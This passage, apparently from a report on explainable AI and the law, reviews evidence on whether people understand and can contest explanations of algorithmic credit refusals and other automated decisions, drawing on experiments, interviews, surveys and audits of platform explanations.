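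| | Data-centric | Features-based | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Accepted the correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Challenged the refusal with wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the refusal that relied on one item | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the refusal that left out income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
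| Average for all five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Thought the information was sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The last three columns show the difference from the data-centric letter in percentage points. Differences of one point or less were not statistically significant.

People who learned more about the algorithm's reasoning felt more confident, but fewer of them challenged the two refusals that resulted from bad reasoning. This drop was largest among people who were shown the exact rule. Belton and colleagues suggest that these readers checked whether the lender had followed the rule and did not ask whether it was sensible. They acknowledge that this is speculative, because they did not design the experiment to find out why the letters had different effects.

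The average of 82% is only slightly higher than the score someone could get without reading any letter. Accepting the approval and challenging every refusal would have been correct in four of the five cases, or 80%, which is better than the average for any of the other three letters. Participants evidently did not do this, since about 94% accepted the correct refusal, but the results for individual cases are more informative than the overall average.

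Two of the three errors are also open to dispute. Belton and colleagues classed a refusal as mistaken if it conflicted with their prediction that the applicant would keep up with payments. The applicant who earned £280,000 had one late payment, had paid off only 2% of their credit and was using 80% of their limit, so a participant who accepted that refusal may have had a good reason. The third error, wrong data, was the only one that participants could verify by comparing the letter with the profile, and more than 90% of them challenged it whichever letter they received.

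An applicant also has to say what is wrong, because the letters stated that the lender would reconsider only if the applicant gave "a valid, appropriate reason". The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports that, of the people who challenged the refusal that involved wrong data, 69% of those with the data-centric letter could pick the right reason from a list, compared with 80% of those with the features-based letter. Multiplying these figures by the shares who challenged the refusal gives the shares of all readers who got both steps right, about 63% and 75%. The features-based letter's advantage is therefore about 12 points for both steps, compared with 2 points for challenging alone.

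### What each test stands in for

Researchers measure comprehension in five main ways, and each approximates a different legal purpose.

| Measure | Example with the decorator's letter | Legal purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | Would the lender approve another applicant with these details? | Understanding the "logic involved" (GDPR, Articles 13 to 15) |
| Predicting the effect of a change | Would the lender have approved her without the missed payment? | Knowing how different data would have changed the result, as the CJEU suggested |
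| Spotting an error | Is anything in the letter wrong? | Contesting the decision (GDPR, Article 22(3)) |
| Choosing a useful next step | Which of four changes would get her the loan? | Recourse, which the ICO names as a use of explanations but Article 22 does not mention |
| Rating one's own understanding | How well do you understand this letter? | At most, the intelligibility that Article 12(1) requires |

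A test of recourse cannot replace a test of contestability because, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, a person who follows advice on recourse trusts that the decision was correct. In the FCA's experiment, the features-based letter made people worse at objecting to bad reasoning but better at choosing a next step. After the five cases, participants saw the correct refusal again and chose which of four changes was most likely to get the application accepted. With the features-based letter, 85% chose correctly, compared with 67% with the data-centric letter.

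The 18-point gain is weak evidence of understanding, though. For this refusal, the features-based letter listed only the applicant's four debt collection accounts, and the right answer was to have fewer of them, so readers could get it right by picking the only item they had seen. The data-centric letter listed six items without indicating which mattered, so its readers had to guess or work it out, perhaps from the gap between the applicant's four accounts and an average of 0.10.

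Participants did much worse on a question about the algorithm's role. Every letter stated that the tool did not make decisions on its own, but only 46% of people with the data-centric letter, and 34% of those with the exact rule, chose the correct answer, that the tool compared applicants with similar profiles and flagged risky ones for manual review. One of the wrong answers also mentioned manual review, so more people may have understood that a human was involved. Someone who does not understand this may not know whether the rules on automated decisions apply to them. A third question is hard to interpret because the main report says it was about debt collection accounts, while the wording in the annex is about annual income.

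### Predicting what a model will do

Earlier experiments also found that seeing how a model works can make its mistakes harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. They pre-registered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model gave everyone the same price for each typical apartment, but it used either two or eight features, and its formula was either visible or hidden.

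As expected, people best predicted the output of a model with two features and a visible formula. Unexpectedly, when the model greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the formula corrected the mistake less than people who could not. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average.

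The last two experiments suggest a remedy. When participants had to estimate each price before they saw the model, those who could see its formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who could see it in the first two experiments. When the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula probably overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd number of bathrooms. A lender could try something similar by asking the decorator to check her data before it gives her the reasons for the refusal.

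Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, fixed a flaw in earlier tests of simulatability. A LIME explanation includes the model's predicted output, so people who see it can copy the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of cases and tested people on another. They recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students studied examples and predicted the model's output for new cases, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In another test, the students predicted how editing the input would change the output.

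The explanations rarely helped. For a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, LIME raised students' accuracy by 11 points, plus or minus about 9, from an average of 71%. A method that compares each case with a typical example raised accuracy by 10 points when students predicted the effect of edits. These were the only two clear improvements among the 20 comparisons in the main results, and about one would appear by chance even if no method worked. With so few students, the experiment could also have missed smaller benefits.

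Other research is similarly discouraging. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which highlighting parts of a picture did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about it. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), people who read explanations in ordinary sentences still struggled to work out what such a system could and could not do.

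The evidence on counterfactuals is mixed, and it matters more for the law because the CJEU suggested them as a possible explanation. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared no explanation with feature attributions, ordinary counterfactuals and counterfactuals that give a range, such as "an income of EUR 35,000 or more". Only the ranges significantly improved both people's understanding of the model and their trust in it, as measured by their behaviour. These improvements were relative to no explanation, so the result does not establish that ranges are better than single values. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports a loan experiment in which participants understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones. Lenders should not assume that people will find a counterfactual easy to use just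 because it is easy to write in plain words.

### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether they understand takes less effort than testing them. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) developed a questionnaire that measures satisfaction, which they define as the degree to which people feel that they understand. They treat satisfaction separately from a person's mental model, or actual picture of how the system works, which needs its own test.

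To check the questionnaire, Hoffman and colleagues asked eight volunteers to rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and false statements. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The questionnaire can apparently detect a very poor explanation, but this test does not show whether it can detect one that is clear but misleading.

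Felt and tested understanding can diverge in either direction. Cheng and colleagues found that showing people the inner workings of a university admissions algorithm improved their test results but not their feeling of understanding, possibly because there was too much information (described in Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*). In the FCA's experiment, by contrast, more information about the algorithm made people more confident and less accurate. A lender therefore can't correct its satisfaction ratings by subtracting a fixed amount for overconfidence.

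One source of overconfidence is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something in more detail than they do. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) treats it as the main bias behind misread AI explanations. Chromik and colleagues looked for this illusion in people who read feature attributions, and found that participants drew conclusions about the whole model from explanations of single decisions. The decorator might similarly conclude from her letter that a missed payment takes more points off everyone's score than a low income does, which is false for an applicant who earns EUR 15,000.

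Xuan and colleagues tested whether 200 people recognised such limits. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation for medical predictions and answered two questions about each. The explanation contained the answer to only one of them, and the correct response to the other was "cannot infer from the explanation". With a chart of the features the model relied on most, 68% got the answerable question right, compared with 53% for a counterfactual. But only 39% recognised that the counterfactual didn't contain the answer to the unanswerable question, and even fewer did so for the other explanations. Those who wrongly thought they had found an answer were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't infer one.

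A study cited in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) found that people new to AI benefit less from explanations than experts do and are more likely to feel satisfied with explanations they have not understood. Most people who receive a refusal letter are new to AI, so these findings may apply to them.

Researchers still rely on ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding a language model's written explanations to charts from explanation methods raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and their ratings of trust from 3.76 to 4.01. These results show that people liked having the text, but the ratings could have risen because it made people overconfident.

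### Questions that an explanation cannot answer

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) applied the same idea to credit with 316 people, most of whom knew little about AI. A model scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Some participants saw SHAP attributions for each applicant, and others saw curves that showed how the score would change as one feature varied. Participants then answered ten questions about two new applicants. The explanation contained the answers to four of the questions, and the correct response to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

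Participants who had only the SHAP explanation answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly, but recognised only 28.7% of the unanswerable ones as unanswerable. One unanswerable question was whether the score would rise if a certain feature increased. SHAP does not show this, as the impossibility theorem for feature attributions proves, but most participants thought it did.

Some participants first practised with a chatbot, which they could not use during the test. One version of the chatbot gave the reason the explanation could not answer a particular question. The full version also provided a second explanation that could answer it.

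| Unanswerable questions recognised | No chatbot | Chatbot that stated the limits | Chatbot that also gave a second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP attributions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

This could partly be because using the chatbot trained participants for the test. They had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants, and it often replied that the explanation could not provide the answer, so they may have learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. But that alone would not explain why people with SHAP and the full chatbot also did better on the answerable questions, with 80.4% correct.

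In earlier interviews with nine people, Xuan and colleagues found that providing more explanations did not reliably correct a misreading. A lender that adds a counterfactual to its SHAP reasons should therefore also say what the SHAP reasons do not show. The decorator's letter could state that the largest loss of points is not necessarily the easiest to recover. About three quarters of the questions participants typed could not be answered from the explanation on their screen. With SHAP, the most common of these were about what the applicant could change.

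Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, offer a scale of how much an explanation helps people work out such things for themselves. Its lowest level above zero covers explanations that only list what the system looked at. Higher levels add examples of correct results, then examples of mistakes, and later the system's reasoning and a diagnosis of its failures. Examples of mistakes let people reject a wrong theory about the system. A letter that only lists reasons ranks near the bottom. Because the scale rates only the explanation, a high level does not prove that any reader understood it.

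### The lender's 45%

Suppose the decorator's lender invites 2,000 of the people it refused to answer a question about their own letters: which of these four changes would have led to an approval? Two hundred people reply, and 90 of them, or 45%, choose correctly. If the 200 were a random sample, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 200) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 points, so the true share would probably be between 38% and 52%.

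Some of the 90 may have guessed. Someone who picks one of four answers at random has a 25% chance of being right, so the usual correction is

(0.45 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.27

If 27% know the answer and the other 73% guess, about 18% of all respondents guess correctly, so 45% in total give the right answer. Correcting for guessing also increases the margin of error to about 9 points.

The figure of 27% depends on how people guess. If everyone who does not know the answer can rule out one absurd option, their chance of guessing correctly rises to one in three, and the corrected score falls to about 18%. But people who have misread the letter may all choose the same wrong answer, and because they are not guessing, the correction would subtract too much. Including "don't know" among the answers, as the FCA did, gives people an alternative to guessing, although some will still guess.

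The 1,800 people who did not reply are a much bigger problem. The lender knows only the limits for all 2,000:

minimum = 90 / 2,000 = 4.5%

maximum = (90 + 1,800) / 2,000 = 94.5%

The minimum applies if none of the others would have chosen correctly, and the maximum if all of them would have. The FCA counted missing answers as wrong, which made little difference in its experiment because only 141 people (1.6%) dropped out. The same rule would reduce the lender's result from 45% to 4.5%.

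The lender could address this better by phoning a random sample of the people who did not reply. A larger mailing would not help if the same kinds of people ignored it. If the lender reached 100 of them by phone and 30 chose correctly, it could estimate that 540 of the 1,800 who did not reply would have done so. Added to the original 90, that makes 630 of 2,000, or 31.5%. This estimate would still assume that the people who answered the phone were typical of those who did not reply to the mailing.

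An average can also hide a group that did no better than chance. Suppose 160 of the 200 respondents are fluent in the letter's language and 80 of them choose correctly, while only 10 of the other 40 do. The total is still 90, but the fluent group scores 50% and the other group scores 25%, the rate expected from guessing, so its corrected score is zero. With 40 people, that group's margin of error is about 13 points, so the lender would need to invite more people from it to be sure.

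Belton and colleagues compared results by age and sex. People aged 18 to 24 judged 77% of cases correctly, the lowest share of any age group, and men and women did equally well. The effects of the four letters did not differ by age or sex. These comparisons are useful, but age and sex are poor substitutes for literacy or language. Researchers can collect more relevant information, as Xuan and colleagues did in their 2023 study, where they recorded participants' education and English proficiency and tested their ability to read graphs.

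### Volunteers, memory and practice

Many of these experiments recruit paid participants from online panels. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) recruited 320 people this way, and only two had less than a high school diploma, as did four of the 200 participants in Xuan and colleagues' 2023 study. The FCA's participants resembled the UK population in median age and ethnicity, but an online panel is still likely to leave out people who have trouble with websites or long texts.

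Participants also judge invented decisions. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) notes that the targets of a decision react differently from observers. That experiment recruited 1,919 US job seekers but asked which hiring systems they preferred, not what they understood. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) tested understanding among 35 job seekers and 35 human resources professionals, who used a tool for assessing fairness in hiring. The sessions lasted 71 minutes on average, far longer than most rejected applicants would spend reading a letter.

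It is hard to know which way using volunteers instead of real loan applicants biases the results. A person who needs the loan might read the letter more carefully than a volunteer, or might be too upset to read past the first line. The FCA paid participants for each correct answer, which encourages attention but does not reproduce the experience of being refused a loan.

Random assignment partly protects the comparison between letters when volunteers differ from real applicants. If volunteers are better readers, the FCA's 82% is too high, but the other letters' results are probably too high as well, so the comparison may still be right. This reasoning fails if weaker readers respond differently to the letters. For example, a long letter might help good readers but confuse everyone else, and testing it only on good readers would then lead to the wrong choice of letter.

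Tests also differ in how much they depend on memory. Hase and Bansal's students could not look back at the examples while making their predictions. A refused applicant normally has the letter in front of her, so a test that lets people reread it is more realistic. But the lender's question might arrive weeks later, when some people have thrown the letter away. Their wrong answers would show that they had forgotten the letter rather than misunderstood it.

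People can also get the right answer without understanding. In an experiment that did not involve AI, the FCA (2026) tested how people compare the cost of credit products. Participants understood the annual percentage rate (APR) poorly, but many assumed that a low APR meant a low total cost. This rule works for many pairs of products but fails when the lower rate comes with a much longer repayment period. If the test had included only pairs for which the rule works, these people would have looked well informed. So a test of refusal letters should include cases in which the obvious answer is wrong, such as an applicant who lost the most points on one factor but could more easily regain points on another.

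The lender has a further advantage because it writes both the letter and the question. If the letter states that an income of EUR 35,000 would have led to approval, and the question asks which income would have done so, nearly everyone can copy the answer. The score would rise even if people could do no more with the letter than before. UK lenders have a practical reason to avoid such questions, because the FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms, where appropriate, to test whether their communications help customers make informed decisions.

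Someone other than the letter's author could write the questions and keep them secret until the letter is final. The questions should cover more than one legal purpose, and at least one should be about a letter with a known error, because readers cannot copy the answer from the letter.

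## Interviews and surveys of experts and affected people

A comprehension test covers only the questions its author thought of. Interviews and surveys let people say what they expected an explanation to include but could not find. They can also show what lawyers, bank staff and regulators would accept as a sufficient explanation, which the law does not specify.

### Legal experts and a refused loan

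*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) is a study in which legal experts judged explanations of credit refusals. The researchers contacted about 30 specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions. Nine completed an online questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. They found the experts through their own professional network, and most were academics.

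Each expert played the in-house legal adviser of a bank that sends refused customers an explanation. The refusals came from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, which the researchers had trained on German loan records from 1973 to 1975. (To modernise the records, they turned marks into euros and ownership of a telephone into ownership of an electric car.)

All the experts saw a global SHAP chart, which shows how much each feature matters on average across all applicants. Each expert also saw two of three local explanations: a SHAP explanation for the individual customer, a table of counterfactuals from DiCE, and a pair of rules from LORE, one for the refusal and one for an approval. The experts judged these explanations for two refusals, one where the model had correctly rated the customer as high-risk and one where it had made a mistake.

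| Explanation | Experts who judged it | Main objections | Could a customer use it to contest the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | Says nothing about the customer's own case | Mostly no |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Confusing charts, too little about individual features | Evenly split |
| DiCE | 6 | Unclear what a counterfactual is and how the software chose these | Yes, by a small majority |
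| LORE | 4 | Unclear format, no account of what other changes would do | Equal numbers said no or were undecided |

There were so few experts that one person could have reversed a small majority. Their comments are more informative than the votes, and the explanations show why the experts struggled. The local SHAP explanation had two charts. In one, a customer's score for "good credit" fell from an average of 0.70 to 0.32, and in the other, the score for "bad credit" rose from 0.30 to 0.68. Each score in the second chart is 1 minus the score in the first, so the chart adds no information, though a reader could easily think it does. The LORE rule began with a checking account value of at most 0.16, without converting this number into euros or a type of account.

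One DiCE table concerned an unemployed customer without a checking account who wanted EUR 1,282 for furniture. According to the table, the model would have rated the customer a good risk if they had an overdrawn checking account and at least three dependants, so a customer who took this as advice would open an account and overdraw it.

The experts also said that information was missing, including the data behind the model, the weight of each feature and the score at which a customer counts as high-risk. One interviewee called the explanations "a very good intermediate level before the final product". This description is fair, because the experts saw software output with short captions, not finished letters. Their criticism is therefore strong evidence against sending customers such output, but weaker evidence about carefully written letters.

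### Where the experts disagreed

State and colleagues analysed the answers using grounded theory, which builds categories from what people say instead of starting with a fixed list. Two researchers, one with a legal and one with a technical perspective, separately labelled each sentence and grouped the labels into themes. They then agreed on six main topics for the questionnaire, such as whether the information was complete and whether it helped customers exercise their rights. They repeated the process for the interviews and compared the results. Using researchers from different fields reduces the risk that one person's views shape the categories, but State and colleagues acknowledge that labelling always involves interpretation and that some of their questions were leading.

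The experts disagreed about counterfactuals. One comment was that customers could use the DiCE table to check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. Another was that a change the customer cannot make does not feel like an explanation. One expert predicted that the table would make customers happy but saw no way to use it to assess discrimination. The study appeared in January 2025, a month before the CJEU suggested that a counterfactual might be sufficient, so the experts did not have that guidance.

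The experts also disagreed on whether customers have to understand an explanation to benefit from it. One thought customers could contest a decision without understanding the explanation, since they would at least know where to inquire further. The CJEU has since taken the opposite view.

In the questionnaire, the experts saw no conflict between the bank's interests and the customer's. In the interviews, some still saw none, but one spoke of "conflicts in many dimensions". The questionnaire had told them to assume that the bank's explanations were truthful, which ruled out the most obvious conflict.

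### What the researchers recommend

State and colleagues recommend combining local with global information, and text with charts. They say the text should use easy language, avoid mathematics and give the reasons for the decision. They also suggest arranging it in layers and offering translations and audio versions.

On contestability, they argue that an explanation must tell people how the model works and why it reached the decision in their case. They consider an explanation that does not do this probably unsuitable under Article 22, because people cannot use it to exercise their rights.

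The researchers also conclude that how much information the controller owes should not depend on the result. Most of the experts wanted the same information whether the outcome was good or bad for the customer, though one would expect less after an approval. It made no noticeable difference to them whether a refusal was correct. This is sensible, because customers cannot know that a refusal is mistaken until they have enough information to check it. The researchers accept that trade secrets can limit the detail given, but not that they can defeat the right to contest the decision.

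The advice on format has less support. Nobody tested a combined explanation on customers, and in the FCA's experiment, Belton and colleagues found that extra information about the algorithm made people worse at challenging bad reasoning. One expert's comment that LORE was "too difficult for a random bank consumer" was also a prediction rather than a test result. One interviewee doubted that an average user exists, which would be a problem for a legal standard based on an average reader.

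### Questions from people outside the field

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked 24 people with little or no experience of AI to vote on whether to adopt a system, after giving them 30 minutes to question a researcher about it. Half considered a system developed for Austria's public employment agency to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work, and half considered a health wristband for older people. In the employment group, five of the 12 voted for the system and six voted against. In the wristband group, 11 of the 12 voted for it.

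Halfway through, participants received a list of questions that earlier researchers had collected from AI developers and designers. The list covered most of the participants' questions about the data and the technology, but none of their questions about the system's purpose, who was responsible for it, how staff would use it or how someone could misuse it. People who saw high risks asked mainly about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it worked. SHAP and LIME do not explain intentions, so a controller that provides only a list of features does not address the main questions of people who see high risks.

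The employment system never went into use, so it had not scored any of the job-seekers in the study. People who have applied for something and been rejected may have other priorities. *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022) asked job applicants about their own rejections. It listed possible contents of an explanation, including the applicant's ranking and the successful candidates' education and experience. An employer would have to take this information from its records and could not always disclose it without revealing other people's data.

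*Contestability on the Margins* considers applicants for land and housing and the intermediaries who help them. It proposes that a system offer to put applicants in touch with an intermediary, instead of only printing contact details. The system could also request more information when a case is close to the cut-off, and its explanations could point out what an applicant should put in context for an appeal. For example, the lender could use its letter to invite the decorator to explain the missed payment. This would help her more than another chart, provided someone at the lender reads her reply.

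Trust can also depend on factors that an explanation of the result leaves out. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people about the use of algorithms to enforce public policy. The participants judged the decision-maker's ability, good intentions and honesty partly by who it was, what type of model it used and where the data came from.

Some researchers conclude that affected people need a justification as well as a description. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue that justifications meet people's information needs and shape whether they accept or contest a decision. Two of the legal experts in *The explanation dialogues* also wanted justifications. However, a persuasive justification could lead someone to accept a mistaken refusal.

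### What people can report about their own understanding

In an October 2025 survey of 2,199 cardholders, reported in PYMNTS's *63% of Cardholders Don’t Understand Credit Limit Decisions*, nearly two thirds said they had little or no understanding of how card issuers decide whether to raise a credit limit. A third felt that at least one decision in the past three years had been unfair, as did nearly 60% of those with poor credit ratings. People with poor ratings are probably refused more often, so the difference does not prove that they receive worse explanations.

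Such answers are good evidence of what people need and expect, and of what is missing. If the decorator says that her letter never explained what "type of occupation" meant, anyone can check this by reading the letter. Her statement that she understood the letter is much weaker evidence that she did. In the interviews by Schmude and colleagues, people became more confident after hearing answers to their questions, but still had trouble judging how much they had understood. Some of the third of cardholders who reported a better understanding may therefore be wrong.

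Interviews and surveys can show what information people want, but to find out whether it would help, someone has to provide it and test what people can then do.

### What the public and bank employees want in a refusal letter

Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025), in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, surveyed 62 members of the public and 37 people from the banking sector. Of the public, 98.4% said that customers are entitled to an explanation after a refusal, and 86.5% of the bank group said that this explanation should be mandatory.

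They differed on the contents. These are the public's choices:

| Information in the explanation | Share of the public who wanted it |
|---|---|
| A full list of the criteria | 83.3% |
| The bank's concerns about the application | 81.7% |
| Who decided | 53.3% |
| The role that AI played | 43.3% |
| Information about the individual decision-maker | 31.7% |

The bank group also wanted the explanation to include the criteria, detailed comments on the rejection and the type of AI used. But a list of the bank's concerns was the group's least popular option. Lui and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the explanation should include these concerns, and present this as a result from both groups, although their figures support it only for the public.

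The samples are also small. The researchers argue that 99 participants are close to a recommended minimum of 100, but that total combines two groups that answered different questionnaires. In the bank group, 19 of 37 people (51.3%) thought that a customer's right to an explanation should come before trade secrets. Members of the public volunteered in response to emails and social media posts, so people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to take part. The survey is better evidence that the two groups value different things than of how many people want each one.

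### What banks and supervisors count as enough

Supervisors tend to ask for more information than banks expect. *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) reports on 13 interviews with staff at three Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. The interviewees saw a list of ten kinds of information, such as the reasons for a particular outcome, the training data and the people accountable for the system. The supervisors considered all ten important for consumer credit, credit risk and detecting money laundering.

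The banks had to say which of ten items a supervisor would need. For consumer credit, one bank chose all ten, while another left out four, including the reasons for a particular outcome and the system's accuracy. The question was only about supervisors, so the second bank's answer doesn't show whether it would give customers reasons. Kuiper and colleagues suggest that bank staff may know the rules less well than supervisors do, or that supervisors ask for everything because it is hard to turn laws into exact requirements.

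The interviews also revealed obstacles inside the banks. One bank hid the details of its mortgage model from the employees who used it, so that nobody could manipulate the results. Those employees could hardly have explained a result to a customer. Another bank said it could explain its credit model to customers, but would first have to find out which kinds of explanation different groups understand.

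In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, about half of the firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, according to Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*. A lender in this position may not be able to describe the procedure it applied, however good its letters are.

*Managing explanations* (2025) is a report from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. According to a summary by CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, it proposes matching the required explainability to the importance of the use and the complexity of the model. An internal chatbot would need less explainability than a system that directly affects customers. This is a reasonable way for supervisors to set priorities, but it does not reduce a lender's duties to a refused applicant under the GDPR.

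Bank staff may also see their role differently from how the law does. A credit risk expert told researchers at HIIG, a German institute for internet research, that "at the end of the day, it's humans who make the decision". A lender that believes this may not count its refusals as automated decisions, but an interview cannot show whether humans play a real part in them.

### Who reads privacy notices

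Survey estimates of how many people read privacy notices differ widely. According to figures from the EU's statistics office, reproduced by BCCCI, 37.6% of recent internet users in the EU said in 2025 that they had read privacy policy statements before sharing personal data, up 1.7 percentage points from 2023. But in a representative YouGov survey for the German internet industry association eco (2026), only 8% of Germans said they read privacy policies in full, and almost 90% skimmed or ignored them. Both results can be right, because people who skim a notice may still say they read it.

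Length is one likely reason. Linklaters' *Who reads privacy notices and why do we have them?* examined a small sample of notices from UK public bodies. Excluding outliers, the notices averaged 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The law firm found them about as hard to read as Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time*. The BBC's notice was the easiest, at roughly the level of the Harry Potter books.

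In a study first released in 2016, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch observed people's behavior instead of asking about it. They invited 543 students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick way to join, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that would have taken about half an hour to read. The terms of service required users to give up their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed this and a clause on sharing data with employers and the US National Security Agency. Someone refused a loan might read the lender's letter more carefully, because the students had little reason to care about NameDrop. But the study shows why a controller should not treat a click on "I agree" as evidence that someone has read the notice.

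*Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025) surveyed 400 people. Nearly 72% already knew about the right of access, but only 29.2% had used it to request their data from a platform. About half of the participants gave curiosity as the main reason for a request. The share who have made a request may be lower among the general public, because the participants were recruited through a survey platform, and researchers often use such platforms to find people who will request and donate their data.

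The ICO's *Public Attitudes Survey on Information Rights 2025* (2025) found that 20% of the UK public felt confident about data privacy, up from 18% a year earlier, while 52% felt cautious. *Choice and consent*, from Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, reports that 78% of 1,504 adults surveyed in 2026 felt they had very little or no real control over how organisations collect and use their personal information. Clearer notices might not make people feel more in control, because knowing what a company does with their data does not let them stop it.

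## Audits, access requests and enforcement cases

Companies and researchers write most of the explanations used in experiments. Outsiders have also checked what explanations people receive from systems in use, by setting up test accounts, requesting their own data from companies and complaining to regulators. Few could examine the model. They could show that an explanation contradicted something they already knew, but rarely that it was complete.

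### Reasons for advertisements, videos and deleted posts

Facebook has long let users click "Why am I seeing this?" on an advertisement. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the advertisements they saw and the explanations that came with them. The researchers then bought advertisements aimed at the same volunteers. Because the researchers had chosen the targeting criteria, they knew what a true explanation would have to include.

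Facebook's explanations named at most one of the advertiser's criteria, usually the one that applied to the most people. An advertiser who targeted people by a sensitive interest could therefore have hidden it by adding a very common criterion. Some explanations also suggested criteria that the advertiser had not used. Facebook began to show more of the criteria in 2019, and in 2023 its owner, Meta, added information about how its models use people's activity, so the findings describe an old version of the explanations. The method also tests only how the explanations describe the advertiser's choices. Facebook's software decides which of the eligible people see an advertisement, and the researchers had no correct answer to check explanations of that step against.

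TikTok introduced a similar feature, "why this video", in December 2022. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) audited it in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, using automated accounts whose history they controlled. The reasons TikTok gave were generic, and some were false because they referred to things the accounts had never done. Automated accounts are useful for detecting this error because their history is known, whereas few people remember every video they have liked. They are less useful for estimating how many real users get false reasons, because a script does not use the app as a person does.

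Most, but perhaps not all, recommendations of this kind fall outside the GDPR's definition of an automated decision. In September, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, finalised its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The DSA, or Digital Services Act, is an EU law on online platforms. Under the guidelines, showing a user specific content might count as a decision, notably if it has serious consequences for her. The EDPB also points out that a platform may explain an advertisement after processing the data, but must give the GDPR notice when it collects the data. An explanation button next to the advertisement therefore cannot replace the notice.

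The DSA also requires platforms to give users reasons when they remove or restrict a post, and to send a record of those reasons to a public EU database. Nearly every decision in the database therefore has a stated reason, so delivery coverage there is almost complete. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed 353 million records from the eight largest social media platforms over the first 100 days. When they compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports, they found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, most of all for X. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) examined 131 million records from November 2023 in *Automated Transparency* and concluded that the database's structure leaves platforms a lot of discretion over what they disclose.

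Much of each record consists of choices from fixed lists, such as whether the post was illegal or broke the platform's terms, so two people with unrelated posts could have almost identical records. However, the database omits personal data, and the message to the user may contain more detail. These studies are good evidence that a complete set of reasons can be uninformative to the public, but weaker evidence about what users learned.

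### Replies to access requests

Outsiders can use the right of access to request information about systems that they cannot test with a script. In *Collectively exercising the right of access* (2018), Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten worked with a group of citizens who sent more than a hundred requests to organisations and judged the replies. Many organisations broke the rules, and the participants did not find the replies effective for learning how organisations processed their data. The quality of the replies varied widely, which the participants noticed only because they could compare replies to similar requests. The study predates the GDPR, so its results do not measure current compliance.

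Access requests still cause more complaints to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) than anything else. They made up 42% of individuals' complaints in 2025, according to a law firm's summary, Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report for 2025* (2026). The DPC sees improvement in most organisations but wants "fuller, more meaningful information" in their replies. Because the 42% is a share of complaints, it doesn't measure how often access requests lead to complaints. Most of these complaints also involved an underlying dispute, for instance with an employer or a bank, so the people who complained are unlikely to be typical of those who made requests.

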